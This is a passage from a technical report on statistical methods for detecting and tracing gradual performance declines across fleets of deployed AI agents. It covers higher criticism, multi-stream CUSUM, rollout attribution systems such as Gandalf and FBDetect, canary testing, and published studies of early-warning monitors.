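Fisher's method does best, and higher criticism does surprisingly badly because a single very low p-value can make its score extremely high even in a healthy fleet, so the limit has to be high as well. *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects* (Donoho and Jin, 2015) reports simulations with 1,000 healthy tests in which the score exceeded 4.77 in 5% of runs and 10.08 in 1%. Donoho and Jin often recommend a variant that ignores p-values below 1/*N*, which lowers these limits to 3.17 and 3.95. But in a fleet of 20, 1/*N* is 0.05, so the variant would ignore the four deployments that matter.

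The z-scores in this example were also unusually close together. With ordinary noise, one of four affected deployments will often reach a z-score of 3, which makes the change easier to detect with higher criticism or the largest z-score. No method here would justify an alert from one day's data if the operator accepts only one false alarm every two years.

Higher criticism is designed for much larger collections of tests. Donoho and Jin simulated a million tests, of which 1,000 were shifted by about 2 standard errors. Averaging all the tests would give a z-score of only 2. However, roughly 32 healthy tests score above 4 by chance, with a standard deviation of 5.6, and the affected tests add another 25, an excess of more than 4 standard deviations. The evidence is clearest around 4, even though the affected tests are centered on 2, because healthy tests very rarely score that high.

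### The detection boundary

The same 2004 paper also describes a limit that no test can overcome. Suppose that *N*^(1−β) out of *N* deployments are affected, and that each of these has a shift of √(2r ln *N*) standard errors. A larger β means fewer affected deployments, and a larger *r* means a stronger effect. The detection boundary is the value of *r* that separates detectable from undetectable faults:

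- r = β − 1/2, for β between 1/2 and 3/4
- r = (1 − √(1 − β))², for β between 3/4 and 1

Below the boundary, as *N* grows, the probabilities of a false alarm and of a missed fault add up to 1 for every possible test, which is no better than guessing. Above it, higher criticism detects the fault with a probability approaching 1, without knowing β or *r*. The largest z-score achieves the same only for β of at least 3/4. For 10,000 deployments, the formulas give:

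| Affected deployments | Smallest detectable shift, best test | Smallest detectable shift, largest z-score |
|---|---|---|
| 63 | 0.96 | 1.41 |
| 40 | 1.36 | 1.58 |
| 10 | 2.15 | 2.15 |
| 5 | 2.50 | 2.50 |

Shifts are in standard errors. These limits are for extremely large numbers of tests, and real fleets need stronger signals. In one of Donoho and Jin's examples, the fault is above the boundary, but its expected score stays below the typical score of healthy data even with ten billion tests. The boundary is most useful for identifying what can't work. For example, in a fleet of 10,000, no analysis of a single day's retry rates will reliably find ten deployments that have each shifted by one standard error.

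*Large-Scale inference with block structure* (Kou and Walther, 2019) reviews results showing that when more than about √*N* deployments are affected, smaller shifts become detectable as the fleet grows. This agrees with the rule for averages above.

Their own results apply to affected tests that are adjacent in a known order. If the ten affected deployments out of 10,000 were all neighbors, for example because the operator had sorted the fleet by server pool, their formula gives a detectable shift of about 1.2 standard errors instead of 2.15. Blocks of only two or three neighbors also lower the detectable shift.

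Real faults also affect some deployments more than others. Cai and Wu (2018) extend the detection boundary to this case in *Optimal Detection For Sparse Mixtures*. They find that, in a basic version of the problem, detectability depends on the largest possible effect, not the average one.

Deployments in a fleet also vary widely in size. A one-point rise is 2.4 standard errors in a deployment with 5,000 sessions a day, but 0.15 in one with 20. Chan (2023) shows in *Thresholding the Higher Criticism Test Statistic for Optimality in a Heterogeneous Setting* that ordinary higher criticism is not optimal in such cases. The remedy is to leave out tests with too little data, trying several cutoffs for the minimum sample size.

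The boundary assumes that noise is independent, and shared noise violates that assumption. *Innovated Higher Criticism for Detecting Sparse Signals in Correlated Noise* (Hall and Jin, 2009) reports that ordinary higher criticism still performs reasonably well with correlated noise, and develops a version adapted to it.

### Monitoring many streams over time

All of these tests use one day of data, but a fault that lasts leaves evidence every day. The simplest extension is to run a separate CUSUM on each signal in each deployment and raise an alarm when the highest CUSUM exceeds a limit. This works best when the fault affects very few of these signals.

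Mei (2010), in *Efficient scalable schemes for monitoring a large number of data streams*, proposes adding up all the CUSUM totals instead. No total can fall below zero, so a deployment that is doing unusually well doesn't cancel out the evidence from one that is getting worse. The deployments also don't have to change on the same day. Mei proves that the sum achieves the shortest possible detection delay, whichever streams are affected, in the limit where false alarms become extremely rare.

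That limit is a long way from normal use. Xie and Siegmund (2013), in *Sequential Multi-Sensor Change-Point Detection*, compared several rules in simulations with 100 independent streams. They set each rule to produce a false alarm about once in 5,000 steps. With a shift of 0.7 standard deviations, close to the 0.75 in the example fleet, the average delays were:

| Streams affected, out of 100 | Highest single stream | Sum of CUSUMs | Xie and Siegmund's mixture rule |
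|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.6 | 103.8 | 59.4 |
| 3 | 33.3 | 41.6 | 26.7 |
| 5 | 28.4 | 26.9 | 18.9 |
| 10 | 23.0 | 15.4 | 11.6 |
| 30 | 16.7 | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| 100 | 12.1 | 3.4 | 2.6 |

With one measurement a day, the delays are in days. When only one stream changes, the sum takes twice as long to detect the change as the highest single stream does, because the sum also includes random noise from the 99 healthy streams. This is consistent with Mei's theorem, which applies when the number of streams stays fixed and false alarms become ever rarer.

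The mixture rule assumes that each stream has a probability p₀ of being affected. For every possible start date, it calculates

Σ ln(1 − p₀ + p₀ × exp(U²/2)),

where U is the stream's accumulated deviation since that date, in standard deviations, or zero if the stream has improved. It triggers an alarm when the highest of these sums exceeds a limit. The formula gives little weight to streams that are probably healthy. With p₀ = 0.1, the value used for the table, a stream at U = 1 adds 0.06 and one at U = 3 adds 2.3. Without the assumption about p₀, they would add 0.5 and 4.5, so 100 healthy streams would contribute much more noise.

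The operator has to guess p₀, but a wrong guess does limited harm, and guessing too high does less harm than guessing too low. Running two versions with different values of p₀ helps when very few streams are affected. With two of 400 streams affected and a shift of 1, it shortened the detection delay from 27.1 steps to 22.9.

*Optimal Sequential Detection in Multi-Stream Data* (Chan, 2015) extends the detection boundary to monitoring over time. If enough streams are affected, an alarm is possible almost immediately. With fewer, the shortest possible delay grows with the logarithm of the total number of streams. With very few, the delay is roughly inversely proportional to the number affected. Chan's rule, a variant of the mixture rule, comes close to these limits. In simulations with 10,000 streams, 100 of which shifted by 1 standard deviation, detection took 4.5 steps with Chan's rule, 12.0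 with Mei's sum, and 13.9 with the highest single stream.

A faulty release may also reach the fleet gradually. Chan simulated this with 100 streams, one more of which changed at each step. With a shift of 0.7, Mei's sum took 15.5 steps to detect the change and the two versions of Chan's rule took 14.9 and 16.0, so the sum had no clear advantage even though it tolerates streams changing at different times. For faults that steadily worsen, *Multi-Sensor Slope Change Detection* (Cao, Xie and Gebraeel, 2015) adapts the mixture rule to look for a slope in an unknown subset of streams.

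Liu and colleagues keep Mei's separate CUSUMs but filter them before adding them up. In one version, each stream contributes only the amount by which its total exceeds a minimum, and in another, only the few highest totals count. A deployment then has to report its total only when it is high. The method comes from sensor networks, where sensors need to limit how much data they send, but it could also suit companies that don't want to share their daily figures.

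### Which method suits which pattern

| Pattern | Suitable method | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The same small change in every deployment | Fleet average with CUSUM | Shared noise limits the z-score |
| All signals in one deployment rise slightly | Sum of z-scores, adjusted for correlation | Misses signals that move in opposite directions |
| Signals lose their usual relationship | Hotelling's T² | Needs a long baseline and ignores direction |
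| A large change in one or two deployments | Largest z-score with Bonferroni | Misses small, widespread changes |
| A moderate change in several of 20 deployments | Fisher's method | Correlation causes false alarms |
| A moderate change in a few of several thousand deployments | Higher criticism | Weak in small fleets |
| A lasting change in an unknown number of deployments | Mixture rule | Assumes independent streams |

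The evidence for these recommendations comes from mathematics and simulations. None of these papers tested its method on agent telemetry, and all but one appeared before 2020. The detection delays reported by Xie and Siegmund and by Chan are for independent, normally distributed data with a known baseline. The worked examples in Donoho and Jin's review use gene measurements from cancer patients.

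Independence is the most doubtful assumption for agents, because deployments often share the same model and servers. An operator could test the methods by adding artificial retries to recorded data from a healthy fleet. This data would contain the real shared noise, so the test would show how much of the calculated advantage remains.

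## Tracing a fleet-wide alarm to its cause

When the example fleet's average retry rate rises from 10% to 11%, an alarm on that average shows the operator when the rate rose and by how much, but not why. Suppose the cause is a fault in pool C, one of five server pools, and 15% of sessions there now need a retry. Each of the 20 deployments sends a fifth of its sessions to pool C, so all their retry rates rise by one percentage point and no deployment stands out.

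### Listing the suspects

The search for the cause starts with the date of the change. By a standard approximation, CUSUM's estimate of this date is off by an average of about 3/δ² days, where δ is the size of the shift, measured in daily standard errors. That is about five days for a single deployment with a shift of 0.75, but the estimate for the fleet average, where the shift is 3.3, is usually right to within a day.

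The operator then lists every change that took effect around that date, including releases, prompt edits, new tools, rebuilt indexes and settings. If the date could be off by five days either way, a team that makes ten changes a week will have about 14 possible causes to check. Large operators have many more. *Gandalf* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) reports that engineers at Microsoft's Azure cloud start more than 300 rollouts a day, and that about 45% of server clusters receive several on the same day.

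MongoDB doesn't run its benchmarks on every version of the code, so any of several versions may have caused a change point. An engineer then runs the tests on the skipped versions in that range. Daly and colleagues warn that a change point can move to a different version, or disappear, as more results come in.

### Splitting the sessions

Next, the operator divides the sessions by pool, version, tool and task type, and compares the rise in each group with the rise in all other sessions. Comparing a group only with its own baseline would be misleading, because after a fleet-wide alarm most groups will have risen. One day of data from the example fleet might look like this:

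| Group that rose most | Sessions | Rise beyond the other sessions | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pool C | 2,000 | 5.0 points | 6.7 |
| Version 1.5 | 2,000 | 3.8 points | 5.0 |
| Refund tasks | 1,000 | 2.2 points | 2.2 |
| Sessions that use the search tool | 3,000 | 0.5 points | 0.8 |

The operator tested 25 groups (five pools, two versions, 12 tools and six task types). With that many groups, chance alone produces at least one z-score of 2.2 or higher about 30% of the time, so the refund tasks' score is weaker evidence than it would be if they were the only group tested. To keep the risk of a false lead at 1% for the whole search, the Bonferroni correction requires a z-score of about 3.4.

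Both pool C and version 1.5 pass this limit, so the operator has to look at them together:

| | Pool C | Other pools |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.4 | 15% of 400 sessions | 10% of 7,600 sessions |
| Version 1.5 | 15% of 1,600 sessions | 10% of 400 sessions |

Version 1.5 didn't cause the alarm. It looks bad only because most of its sessions run in pool C. If pool C ran nothing but version 1.5, and no other pool ran it, the operator couldn't tell from the data whether the version or the pool was at fault, and would have to send some sessions of each version to the other pools to find out.

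The group with the highest z-score also tends to look worse than it is, because the operator picked it for its high score. It is safer to pick the group using one day's sessions and test it again on the next day's. The second test covers only one group, so it needs no correction for multiple comparisons.

### Reproducing the fault

A difference between groups is only a correlation. To confirm the cause, the operator has to run the same work with and without the suspect change. *Learning to Learn to Predict Performance Regressions in Production at Meta* (2022) describes a system Meta uses for this purpose, ServiceLab, which replays past production traffic on suspect changes.

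With agents, the operator could replay recorded first requests, but only with copies or simulations of the tools, because replaying a support session with the real ones could issue a second refund. Agents also behave differently from run to run, so a single failed replay is weak evidence. To have an 80% chance of confirming a rise from 10% to 11% at the usual 5% significance level, the operator would need almost 15,000 runs with the change and as many without it. For the rise from 10% to 15% in pool C, about 700 of each are enough, so it helps to narrow the search before trying to reproduce the fault. OpenAI's engineers worked in a similar order on Codex. The retention model's results suggested a problem with older hardware, and the engineers then supported this with evaluations on each hardware type.

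### Staged releases and tests that allow repeated checks

The search is much easier if a change reaches only part of the fleet at first. In a staged release, the operator gives a new version to a small group, then extends it step by step if nothing goes wrong. Azure releases changes first to internal test environments, then to "canary" and "pilot" regions, lightly used regions, busier ones, and finally the two halves of its paired regions.

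In a canary test, the operator randomly assigns some users to the new version and others to a control group that keeps the old one. Both groups experience the same weekly patterns and slowdowns at the model provider, so this noise largely cancels out when the operator compares them. Because assignment is random, a lasting difference between the groups comes from the new version.

Engineers want to stop a bad release as soon as possible, so they keep checking the results. Ordinary statistical tests are valid for only one check. In *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022), Netflix engineers simulated 100 canary tests in which the two versions were identical. They checked for a difference at the 5% level after every new pair of measurements, up to 5,000 pairs. Two standard tests raised false alarms in 64 and 57 of the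 100 runs, while the engineers' own sequential test raised none.

The sequential test compares whole distributions. For every number of seconds, it takes the share of measurements below that number and draws a margin of error around it. The margin is

ε = 0.85 × √( (ln ln(e·n) + 0.8 × ln(1612/α)) / n ),

where *n* is the number of measurements for one version and α is the accepted probability of error for that version. This margin holds at every value of *n* simultaneously, so the engineer can check as often as desired. The test raises an alarm when the margins of the two versions no longer overlap somewhere. With a total error of 5%, the share of sessions below some latency has to differ by at least this much:

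| Sessions per version | If the operator checks once | If the operator checks at any time |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9.4 points | 17.8 points |
| 10,000 | 3.0 points | 5.7 points |
| 100,000 | 0.9 points | 1.8 points |

The test also stops when any remaining difference must be smaller than the developer's chosen tolerance. With a tolerance of 10 points, it stops after at most about 13,000 sessions per version.

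Lindon and colleagues report two real cases from Netflix. In one, videos were taking longer to start, and the test detected this after about 65 seconds. In the other, a bug stopped playback on several kinds of device, and the test detected the drop in the rate of successful starts in about 11 seconds. Netflix's previous method would have needed 30 minutes or more. Two successes chosen by the test's developers don't show how often it misses a regression, and the test's detection times depend on Netflix's very high traffic.

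The table shows that slow degradation is hard to catch with a canary test. Detecting a one-point difference takes about 330,000 sessions per version, or 66 days of the example fleet's traffic split in half. The engineers wanted to catch rare but very slow starts, but a fault that makes 0.8% of requests extremely slow moves the distribution by only 0.8 points, and detecting it takes over half a million requests per version. A test designed for a single rate needs far fewer sessions, but still about the 15,000 calculated above. A short canary test therefore protects against large regressions, but small ones pass it and have to be found in the fleet afterward.

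Adjusting for what the operator already knows about each user or device can shorten the test. *Anytime-Valid Linear Models and Regression Adjusted Causal Inference in Randomized Experiments* (2022) shows this on data from a streaming canary test. For agents, the length and type of the first request would be natural variables to adjust for.

### How Gandalf links faults to rollouts

Gandalf, the system that gives the Azure paper its title, watches many overlapping rollouts and decides which of them to stop. It works as follows:

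1. It groups similar error messages into fault types and forecasts each type's frequency from the past 30 days. A count more than four standard deviations from the forecast is an anomaly.
2. Each fault votes for every component that the same machine received before the fault, and vetoes every component that the machine received afterward.
3. Gandalf lines up the machines by the time since their own update and adds up the votes.
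4. It drops a suspect if fewer than 80% of the machines with the fault had received the update in the period.
5. It blames the component with the highest score, and gradually reduces the weight of older rollouts.
6. A classifier trained on engineers' verdicts about earlier rollouts decides whether enough machines, clusters and customers are affected to justify stopping.

The score in step 5 is

Σ wᵢ × ln( (Pᵢ − B + 1) / (B + 1) ).

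Pᵢ is the number of votes in the first hour, the first 24 hours, the first 72 hours or the whole period since the update, and the corresponding weights wᵢ are 8, 4, 2 and 1. B is the number of vetoes from the 72 hours before the update. If 20 faults occur within an hour after the update and three occurred before it, the first term is 8 × ln(18/4), or about 12. If 15 occurred before it, the first term is about −7.8 because the fault was already common.

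Aligning data by each machine's own update date would help with agents too. Suppose an operator rolls out a faulty release to the 20 example deployments over ten days, two per day. A chart by calendar date shows a slow climb that could have many causes. If the operator compares each deployment's first day on the new release with its baseline, the rise appears at the same point in all of them. Those first days fall on ten different dates, so averaging across them removes most of the shared noise. With 0.5 points of shared noise, the one-point rise has a z-score of about 3, compared with 1.7 when every deployment changes on the same day.

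Gandalf has a fast part that examines the hour before and after each update and decides in about five minutes. A slower part searches 30 days of data and takes about three hours. For updates to the software on Azure's machines, Li and colleagues report that Gandalf caught 155 critical failures in 2018 and that 92.4% of its alarms were correct. They also report 100% recall, meaning that no bad rollout caused a high-impact outage, but that figure doesn't count small degradations.

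For management services, Gandalf checked more than 1,200 regional rollouts. It raised 39 alarms, two of them false, and missed two real faults. The paper reports a recall of 99.8%, but recall normally means the share of real faults caught, which here is 37 of 39, or 94.9%. The higher figure seems to be the share of approved rollouts that were safe.

Tests that removed individual steps show that timing alone does little to identify the cause when many rollouts overlap. Without the reduced weight for old rollouts, precision fell by 58.8% and recall by 12.7%, because Gandalf kept attributing new faults to earlier releases. Adding the check on which machines had received the update raised precision by 77%. Gandalf also relied on engineers' knowledge. Removing the custom weights they had given to new fault types reduced recall by 73.2%.

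People can reject a correct diagnosis. In one case, Gandalf stopped an update because a component other than the one being updated had begun to fail. The team responsible insisted from experience that the failures were unrelated, and the release manager asked to bypass the decision. Gandalf stopped the update again at the next stage, and a deeper investigation then confirmed the fault. Li and colleagues concluded that engineers need to see the evidence behind each decision.

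### How FBDetect ranks suspect changes

FBDetect, the Meta system that reduced 3.96 million possible changes to 217 reports in a month, looks for much smaller effects than Gandalf. Checking whether a measurement has since returned to normal eliminates 99.7% of those changes. To balance speed and sensitivity, FBDetect runs two configurations side by side on Meta's largest platform. One looks for regressions of 3% in three hours of data. The other looks for regressions of 0.005% in four hours of data, then uses six more hours of data to check whether they last.

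For each remaining regression, FBDetect lists the code and configuration changes that took effect just before it and ranks them by three kinds of evidence. The first is how much of the regression comes from calls that involve the changed code. In an example from Yoon and colleagues, a subroutine's share of processor time rises from 9% to 14%. Calls that involve the changed code account for four of those five points, so the change explains 80% of the rise. FBDetect also compares the wording of the regression report with the description of each change, and looks for other measurements that changed at the same time.

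The first of these methods would suit agents. If the fleet has 100 more sessions with a retry each day than usual, and 80 of those extra sessions involve a search tool that changed last week, that tool is a likely cause. Nobody has reported results from using this method on agents.

FBDetect suggested causes for 75 of the 217 regressions, and developers confirmed that the true cause was among its top three suggestions in 71 of them. Developers working by hand found the cause of only six more. Yoon and colleagues then examined 61 real regressions for which the system had named no correct cause:

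| Reason | Cases |
|---|---|
| No clear single cause, usually a new feature made of many changes | 28 |
| FBDetect considered the right change but had too little confidence in it | 12 |
| FBDetect had no record of the change | 11 |
| A failure in production, with no code or configuration change | 5 |
| The right change ranked below third place | 5 |

Agent operators should expect more cases with no record of a change, because model providers often don't announce changes to their servers or software. Correct alarms can also go unheeded. FBDetect detected two of the four performance incidents on Meta's largest platform in 2023, but developers didn't act in time.

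### Grouping traces with language models

Gandalf and FBDetect need measurements and error codes. Agents also produce text, and several companies now sell tools that use a language model to read many traces and group those with similar problems.

Signals, a tool from the monitoring software company Splunk, uses a reasoning model to turn each session into structured notes, then analyze the notes together and compare the patterns with known issues. Splunk cites its own paper, *Signals: Continuous Diagnostics of AI Agents*, for an F1 score of 91.4% on recorded runs from selected public benchmarks, compared with 73.7% for the same model reading the traces in a single pass. F1 combines the share of reported issues that are real with the share of real issues found. To count as a match, a reported issue had to have the right component and type of problem. The test didn't use production traffic,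 and Splunk says the severity ratings and suggested fixes need separate validation.

Another vendor's report, Arize's *How Signal found two hidden retry loops in our production agent Alyx*, describes a similar tool running on the company's own agent. In one loop, the agent marked a task as blocked although it was already blocked, received an error, and tried again until the session was canceled. In the other, it called a tool for listing datasets with an empty identifier. It received an error message with instructions to get a valid identifier from that same tool, so it called the tool 43 times in a 227-second run. The run's status was still "OK". Engineers fixed both problems with small code changes and added tests to keep them from returning.

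These fixes are good evidence that the two loops were real. But Arize doesn't say how many of the 34 issues that Signal raised in 30 days were real, or what Signal missed. A simple count of identical calls per session would also have flagged the 43 repeats. The retry rate would not, because it counts a session with 43 repeats the same as a session with one. The language model mainly adds an explanation, in this case that the error message was causing the agent to loop.

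A model that reads a few traces can easily report a pattern that isn't real. *Insights Generator* (2026) therefore tests each hypothesis on every trace and compares how often the pattern occurs in successful and failed runs. *ProbeAgent* (2026), which works in test environments, requires the description of a failure group to fit every failure in the group and exclude similar failures outside it. An operator who tests dozens of such hypotheses still needs to correct for the number of tests. Earlier methods also become much less accurate at locating a fault as traces get longer, according to *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026).

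### Overlapping causes, delays and simultaneous experiments

The search described so far assumes one cause. When several changes overlap, as they did in Claude Code in 2026, the operator can remove the strongest cause and search again. If repairing pool C eliminates only 60 of the 100 extra sessions with a retry, something else accounts for the other 40. Tools for agents have had little testing on overlapping causes. The survey *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) describes one method for locating faults. Its developers list single-cause test scenarios among its limitations and leave validation on production traces to future work.

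A delayed failure can be attributed to the wrong change. In one Azure case, machines crashed 24 to 72 hours after a network update, and Gandalf still identified the update correctly. In another, a faulty update deleted an important folder without causing immediate errors. A different update later failed because the folder was missing, and Gandalf attributed the failure to that second update. The same mistake could happen with an agent if a release damaged its stored memory or retrieval index and the damage appeared only when a user asked about the missing material.

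Simultaneous experiments don't spoil a comparison as long as each one assigns users at random and independently, because every other experiment then affects both groups equally. Interactions are harder. Suppose two experimental features each run in half of the sessions, and retries increase only where both are on:

| | Feature B off | Feature B on |
|---|---|---|
| Feature A off | 10% | 10% |
| Feature A on | 10% | 14% |

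The fleet average is 11%. When analyzed separately, each feature appears to add two points, so both look like causes, and turning off either one solves the problem. The table makes this obvious for two features, but six features have 64 combinations, and the example fleet has only about 156 sessions a day per combination.

### Acting before the cause is known

An operator can limit the harm before finding the cause. Rolling back a suspect release is usually the fastest response, but it gets harder as engineers build further changes on top of the release. A rollback can also test whether the release caused the alarm. If the operator restores the old version in ten randomly chosen deployments for four days, a true one-point effect produces a z-score of about 3.3 between the two halves of the fleet, and noise shared by both halves cancels out. Restoring the old version everywhere protects more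 users, but the operator can then only compare results from before and after the rollback.

Some changes can't be rolled back. A customer can't restore a provider's old server software, and reinstalling an old release won't repair a damaged index. But the operator can often work around a fault before anyone knows its cause, for example by moving traffic out of pool C.

Freezing releases stops the list of possible causes from growing and keeps later data comparable. It also delays repairs and security updates, so a freeze makes most sense when it is short and allows exceptions. The evidence needed to stop a release depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Li and colleagues found that small teams preferred few false alarms, while teams running critical services accepted more of them to avoid missing a fault.

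Collecting more traces is the easiest response, provided the operator chooses them well. In the example fleet, the fault causes a retry in about 1% of all sessions, 9% of sessions with a retry, and 33% of sessions with a retry in pool C. A reviewer who reads 30 traces from the pool C group will see the fault about ten times, compared with less than once in 30 random traces. *Signals* (Chen, Hafeez and Paracha, 2026), which is unrelated to Splunk's product, reports that 82% of the traces chosen by its method were informative, compared with 54% of randomly sampled traces.

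The reviewer also needs healthy sessions of the same type for comparison. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) recommends that traces record which agent acted, how agents passed work to each other and the results of safety filters, with the time and status of every step. An operator who starts recording this detail only after the alarm will have no equally detailed healthy traces from before the change. Operators can avoid this by always recording a small sample of sessions in full detail.

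## How well early warning has worked, and what it misses

In most published tests of early warning on agents, a monitor checks each step of a single session to detect failure before the session ends. This is much easier to test than detecting a decline over weeks, because the researchers know how each session ended and can count how often the monitor was right.

### Warnings within a session

In *Early Diagnosis of Wasted Computation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Failure-Aware Observability*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) used fixed rules to raise warnings in a system with one agent to direct the work, one to search and one to run code. Triggers included repeating an action, finding nothing new for several steps and hitting a series of tool errors. The system attempted 165 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, with a limit of eight steps per question. It failed to produce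 a usable answer to 67 of them, and 56 of those runs had a warning. On average, 58.1% of the tokens in these 56 runs came after the first warning. The average was 54.5% for the easiest questions, 63.8% for the middle level and 46.8% for the hardest.

Successful runs had warnings too, so an operator could not save all of those tokens by stopping every run with a warning. The paper's tables list 83 runs with a warning, so 27 of the 98 runs with a usable answer must have had one. Stopping at the first warning would have lost more than a quarter of the usable answers. In one of these runs, the code agent failed three times before the system reached an answer that its sources supported well.

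The definition of failure also limits the result. A usable answer could still be wrong, and only 12 of the 30 that the researchers checked were correct. Some runs failed because the system stopped them for repeating themselves, so the loop warning was partly an early stage of the event it was supposed to predict. In a ten-question pilot, the system changed its search after a warning, and only 30.4% of tokens in failed runs came after the warning. But just one failed run had a warning, so this figure is very weak evidence.

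Ordinary telemetry correlated less strongly with failure than the rules' warnings did. The correlation was 0.55 for having any warning, 0.39 for the tool error rate, 0.27 for total tokens and 0.18 for the number of tool calls.

In *PrefixGuard*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network on finished runs labeled as successes or failures. After each step, the network estimates the probability that the run will fail within a chosen number of further steps. They tested it on data covering 17 agents and 39 models, using runs from four benchmarks that include customer service, web browsing and command-line work. With a threshold meant to give false alarms in 10% of successful runs, PrefixGuard caught between 56.1% and 93.0% of failures, depending on the benchmark.

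PrefixGuard also raised alarms earlier than older methods, which mostly raised them just before a run ended. On the paper's measure of how early alarms come, PrefixGuard scored between 0.15 and 0.39, and the older methods scored between 0.03 and 0.12. Training PrefixGuard to look further ahead produced earlier alarms, but it then caught fewer failures on some benchmarks.

Huang and colleagues did not measure how well PrefixGuard works on new tasks or agents. The benchmark's success labels are another weakness. Of 265 customer service runs labeled successful, 21 broke one of five rules, such as the rule that refunds must go to the original payment method or the customer's gift card. A monitor trained on those labels learns to treat such runs as healthy.

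*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) describes a monitor that needs no examples of failure. It learns from healthy runs what usually follows each step, then uses CUSUM to add up how far a new run departs from that pattern. Some versions of its telemetry include retries, latency and context use, so it comes closest to the signals discussed here, but the final configuration omits wall-clock latency because it depended too much on the machine.

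Dubey tested the monitor mainly by introducing faults into running agents. It detected loops in 48% to 100% of cases, depending on the dataset, and cascades of tool errors in 17% to 100%. When a tool returned the wrong document, the monitor detected the fault in at most 20% of cases. The paper reports 2,823 runs in total but is inconsistent about whether all of them or only 770 used real tools.

Simple checks of the results did better than the statistical monitor on the same runs. One check recalculated a total from the data the agent had received, and another confirmed that the agent had made every call the task required.

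| Method | Failed runs flagged | Successful runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed warning rules | 84% | 28% |
| PrefixGuard | 56% to 93% | 10% intended |
| Statistical monitor trained on healthy runs | 54% | 17% |
| Checks of totals and required calls | 96% | 0% |

Only the last two rows come from the same tasks. The checks also depend on knowing which calls a task requires and how to calculate its answer, which is rarely possible for open-ended work. But when Dubey returned 55 failed runs to an earlier step and told the agent which check had failed, 45% of them succeeded, compared with 16% when the agent simply tried again from the same point. Across all 120 runs, these recoveries would raise the success rate from 52% to 73%.

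An operator who runs a model on its own machines can also monitor the model's internal calculations. Khan and Khan (2026) tested this idea in a small feasibility study, *The Cognitive Companion*. They trained their detector on only 35 examples with approximate labels, and intervening sometimes worsened results on structured tasks.

### When the model changes

Dubey also tested whether the monitor works on another model without recalibration. A monitor calibrated on Qwen2.5 7B had an AUROC of 0.527 on runs by Llama 3.1 8B, and it raised false alarms in 75% of the healthy Llama runs. AUROC is the probability that the monitor gives a random failed run a higher score than a random healthy one, so guessing scores 0.5. Recalibrating the monitor on healthy Llama runs raised its AUROC to 0.885.

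An alarm threshold can fail even when the monitor's scores still help distinguish failing runs from healthy ones. On 1,882 runs that other researchers had collected, Dubey's monitor reached an AUROC of 0.745. But at a threshold meant to allow false alarms in 5% of healthy runs, it caught only 4.8% of failures, about as many as an alarm that goes off at random in 5% of runs.

An operator therefore has to recalibrate after a model change, but resetting any baseline can hide a real decline. If a provider changes the model without telling anyone, a sudden jump in false alarms might be the operator's first sign of it, though the alarms wouldn't show whether the agent had become better or worse.

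None of these studies shows that adding up weak signals across sessions works. They do suggest a new signal to track, the share of sessions that trigger a warning, though nobody has tested it on a real fleet. Suppose a monitor catches 75% of failed sessions and raises false alarms in 10% of successful ones. If the failure rate across the example fleet's 10,000 daily sessions rises from 2% to 3%, the share with a warning rises from 11.3% to about 12.0%. That increase is about two standard errors of the daily share, and CUSUM would detect it in about four days if sessions were independent.

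### Evidence on slower declines

The best test of early warning over a longer period gave a negative result. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, 2026), three models each held 30 conversations of 100 turns. They had to track something that changed at every turn, such as the stock in several warehouses, and answer a question about it. The full conversation stayed in the context. Accuracy fell from about 60% in the first five turns to about 10% after turn 20. When the model instead received a correct summary of the current state at each turn, its accuracy over the whole conversation was 52 to 59 percentage points higher.

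Several measures of answer quality barely reacted, and one improved. For GPT-4o-mini, accuracy fell from 61% to 8%, while the similarity between repeated answers to the same question rose from 0.94 to 0.98. An operator watching for erratic answers would have thought the model was becoming more reliable. This can happen because a model with the wrong number of crates in its context can still calculate from that number correctly and consistently.

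The decline also began too early for a detector to learn a healthy baseline. Şenol therefore ran further tests on the conversations with correct summaries, where accuracy stayed high until the questions became harder or easier on a fixed schedule. A CUSUM based on accuracy detected 6 of 18 these changes in one model and 1 of 18 in another. A rule based on the coherence of the reasoning signaled 11 and 16, but it also raised alarms in 6 and 3 of the 12 conversations where the difficulty didn't change.

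Part of the trouble was the design of the monitor, which couldn't raise an alarm before turn 40 even though some changes came at turn 34. A later version without this restriction still detected fewer than half the changes from coherence, and usually later than it could have detected them from accuracy. The larger problem is that a single conversation contains little data. Şenol calculated the smallest drop that a test has an 80% chance of detecting, starting from 80% accuracy and using the last 20 turns:

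| Conversations combined | Smallest detectable drop, single check | In simulations of the full monitor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 points | About 50 points |
| 6 | 10 points | 20 points |
| 18 | 5 points | 10 points |

The real changes were between 10 and 30 points, so one conversation was rarely enough to detect them. When Şenol combined six conversations, CUSUM detected all three types of scheduled change in both models. This is the closest evidence that combining sessions works, but it is far from proof. The test used the correct answers, which an operator normally doesn't have. It also included only two groups of unchanged conversations per model, and CUSUM raised a false alarm on one of the four. Even a model with no alarms in two groups could have an actual false-alarm rate as high as 78%. Showing that the rate is below 5% would take 59 groups without an alarm, or 354 conversations.

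The models in Şenol's study answered questions without using tools, so the study has no data on retries. Şenol also didn't test conversation length as a warning signal, although accuracy fell as conversations got longer.

*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) reports much larger effects over hundreds of interactions, based on 847 simulated workflows. Task success falls from 87.3% to 50.6%, token use rises by 52% and tasks take 63% longer, though the paper calls these losses "projected". An index of 12 behaviors shows the first signs of drift after a median of 73 interactions. These results show what would happen if agents drifted as Rath assumed, but not how often real agents drift or whether the index would detect it.

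### Twenty-two silent incidents in one system

Between 9 April and 2 June 2026, Wu documented 22 incidents in a personal assistant in real use, which ran about 40 scheduled jobs to collect information and send messages to its owner. In each incident, something had failed while the automated checks kept passing. The failures went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days.

People discovered about 70% of the incidents by reading the system's output and noticing something odd, such as a digest that seemed shallow or an expected message that hadn't arrived. The system's 4,286 unit tests and 827 other checks found almost none, which is expected because Wu included only failures that the checks had missed. A more useful review of 15 incidents found that the checks in place beforehand would have fully prevented none of them, while those added afterward would stop 13 from recurring.

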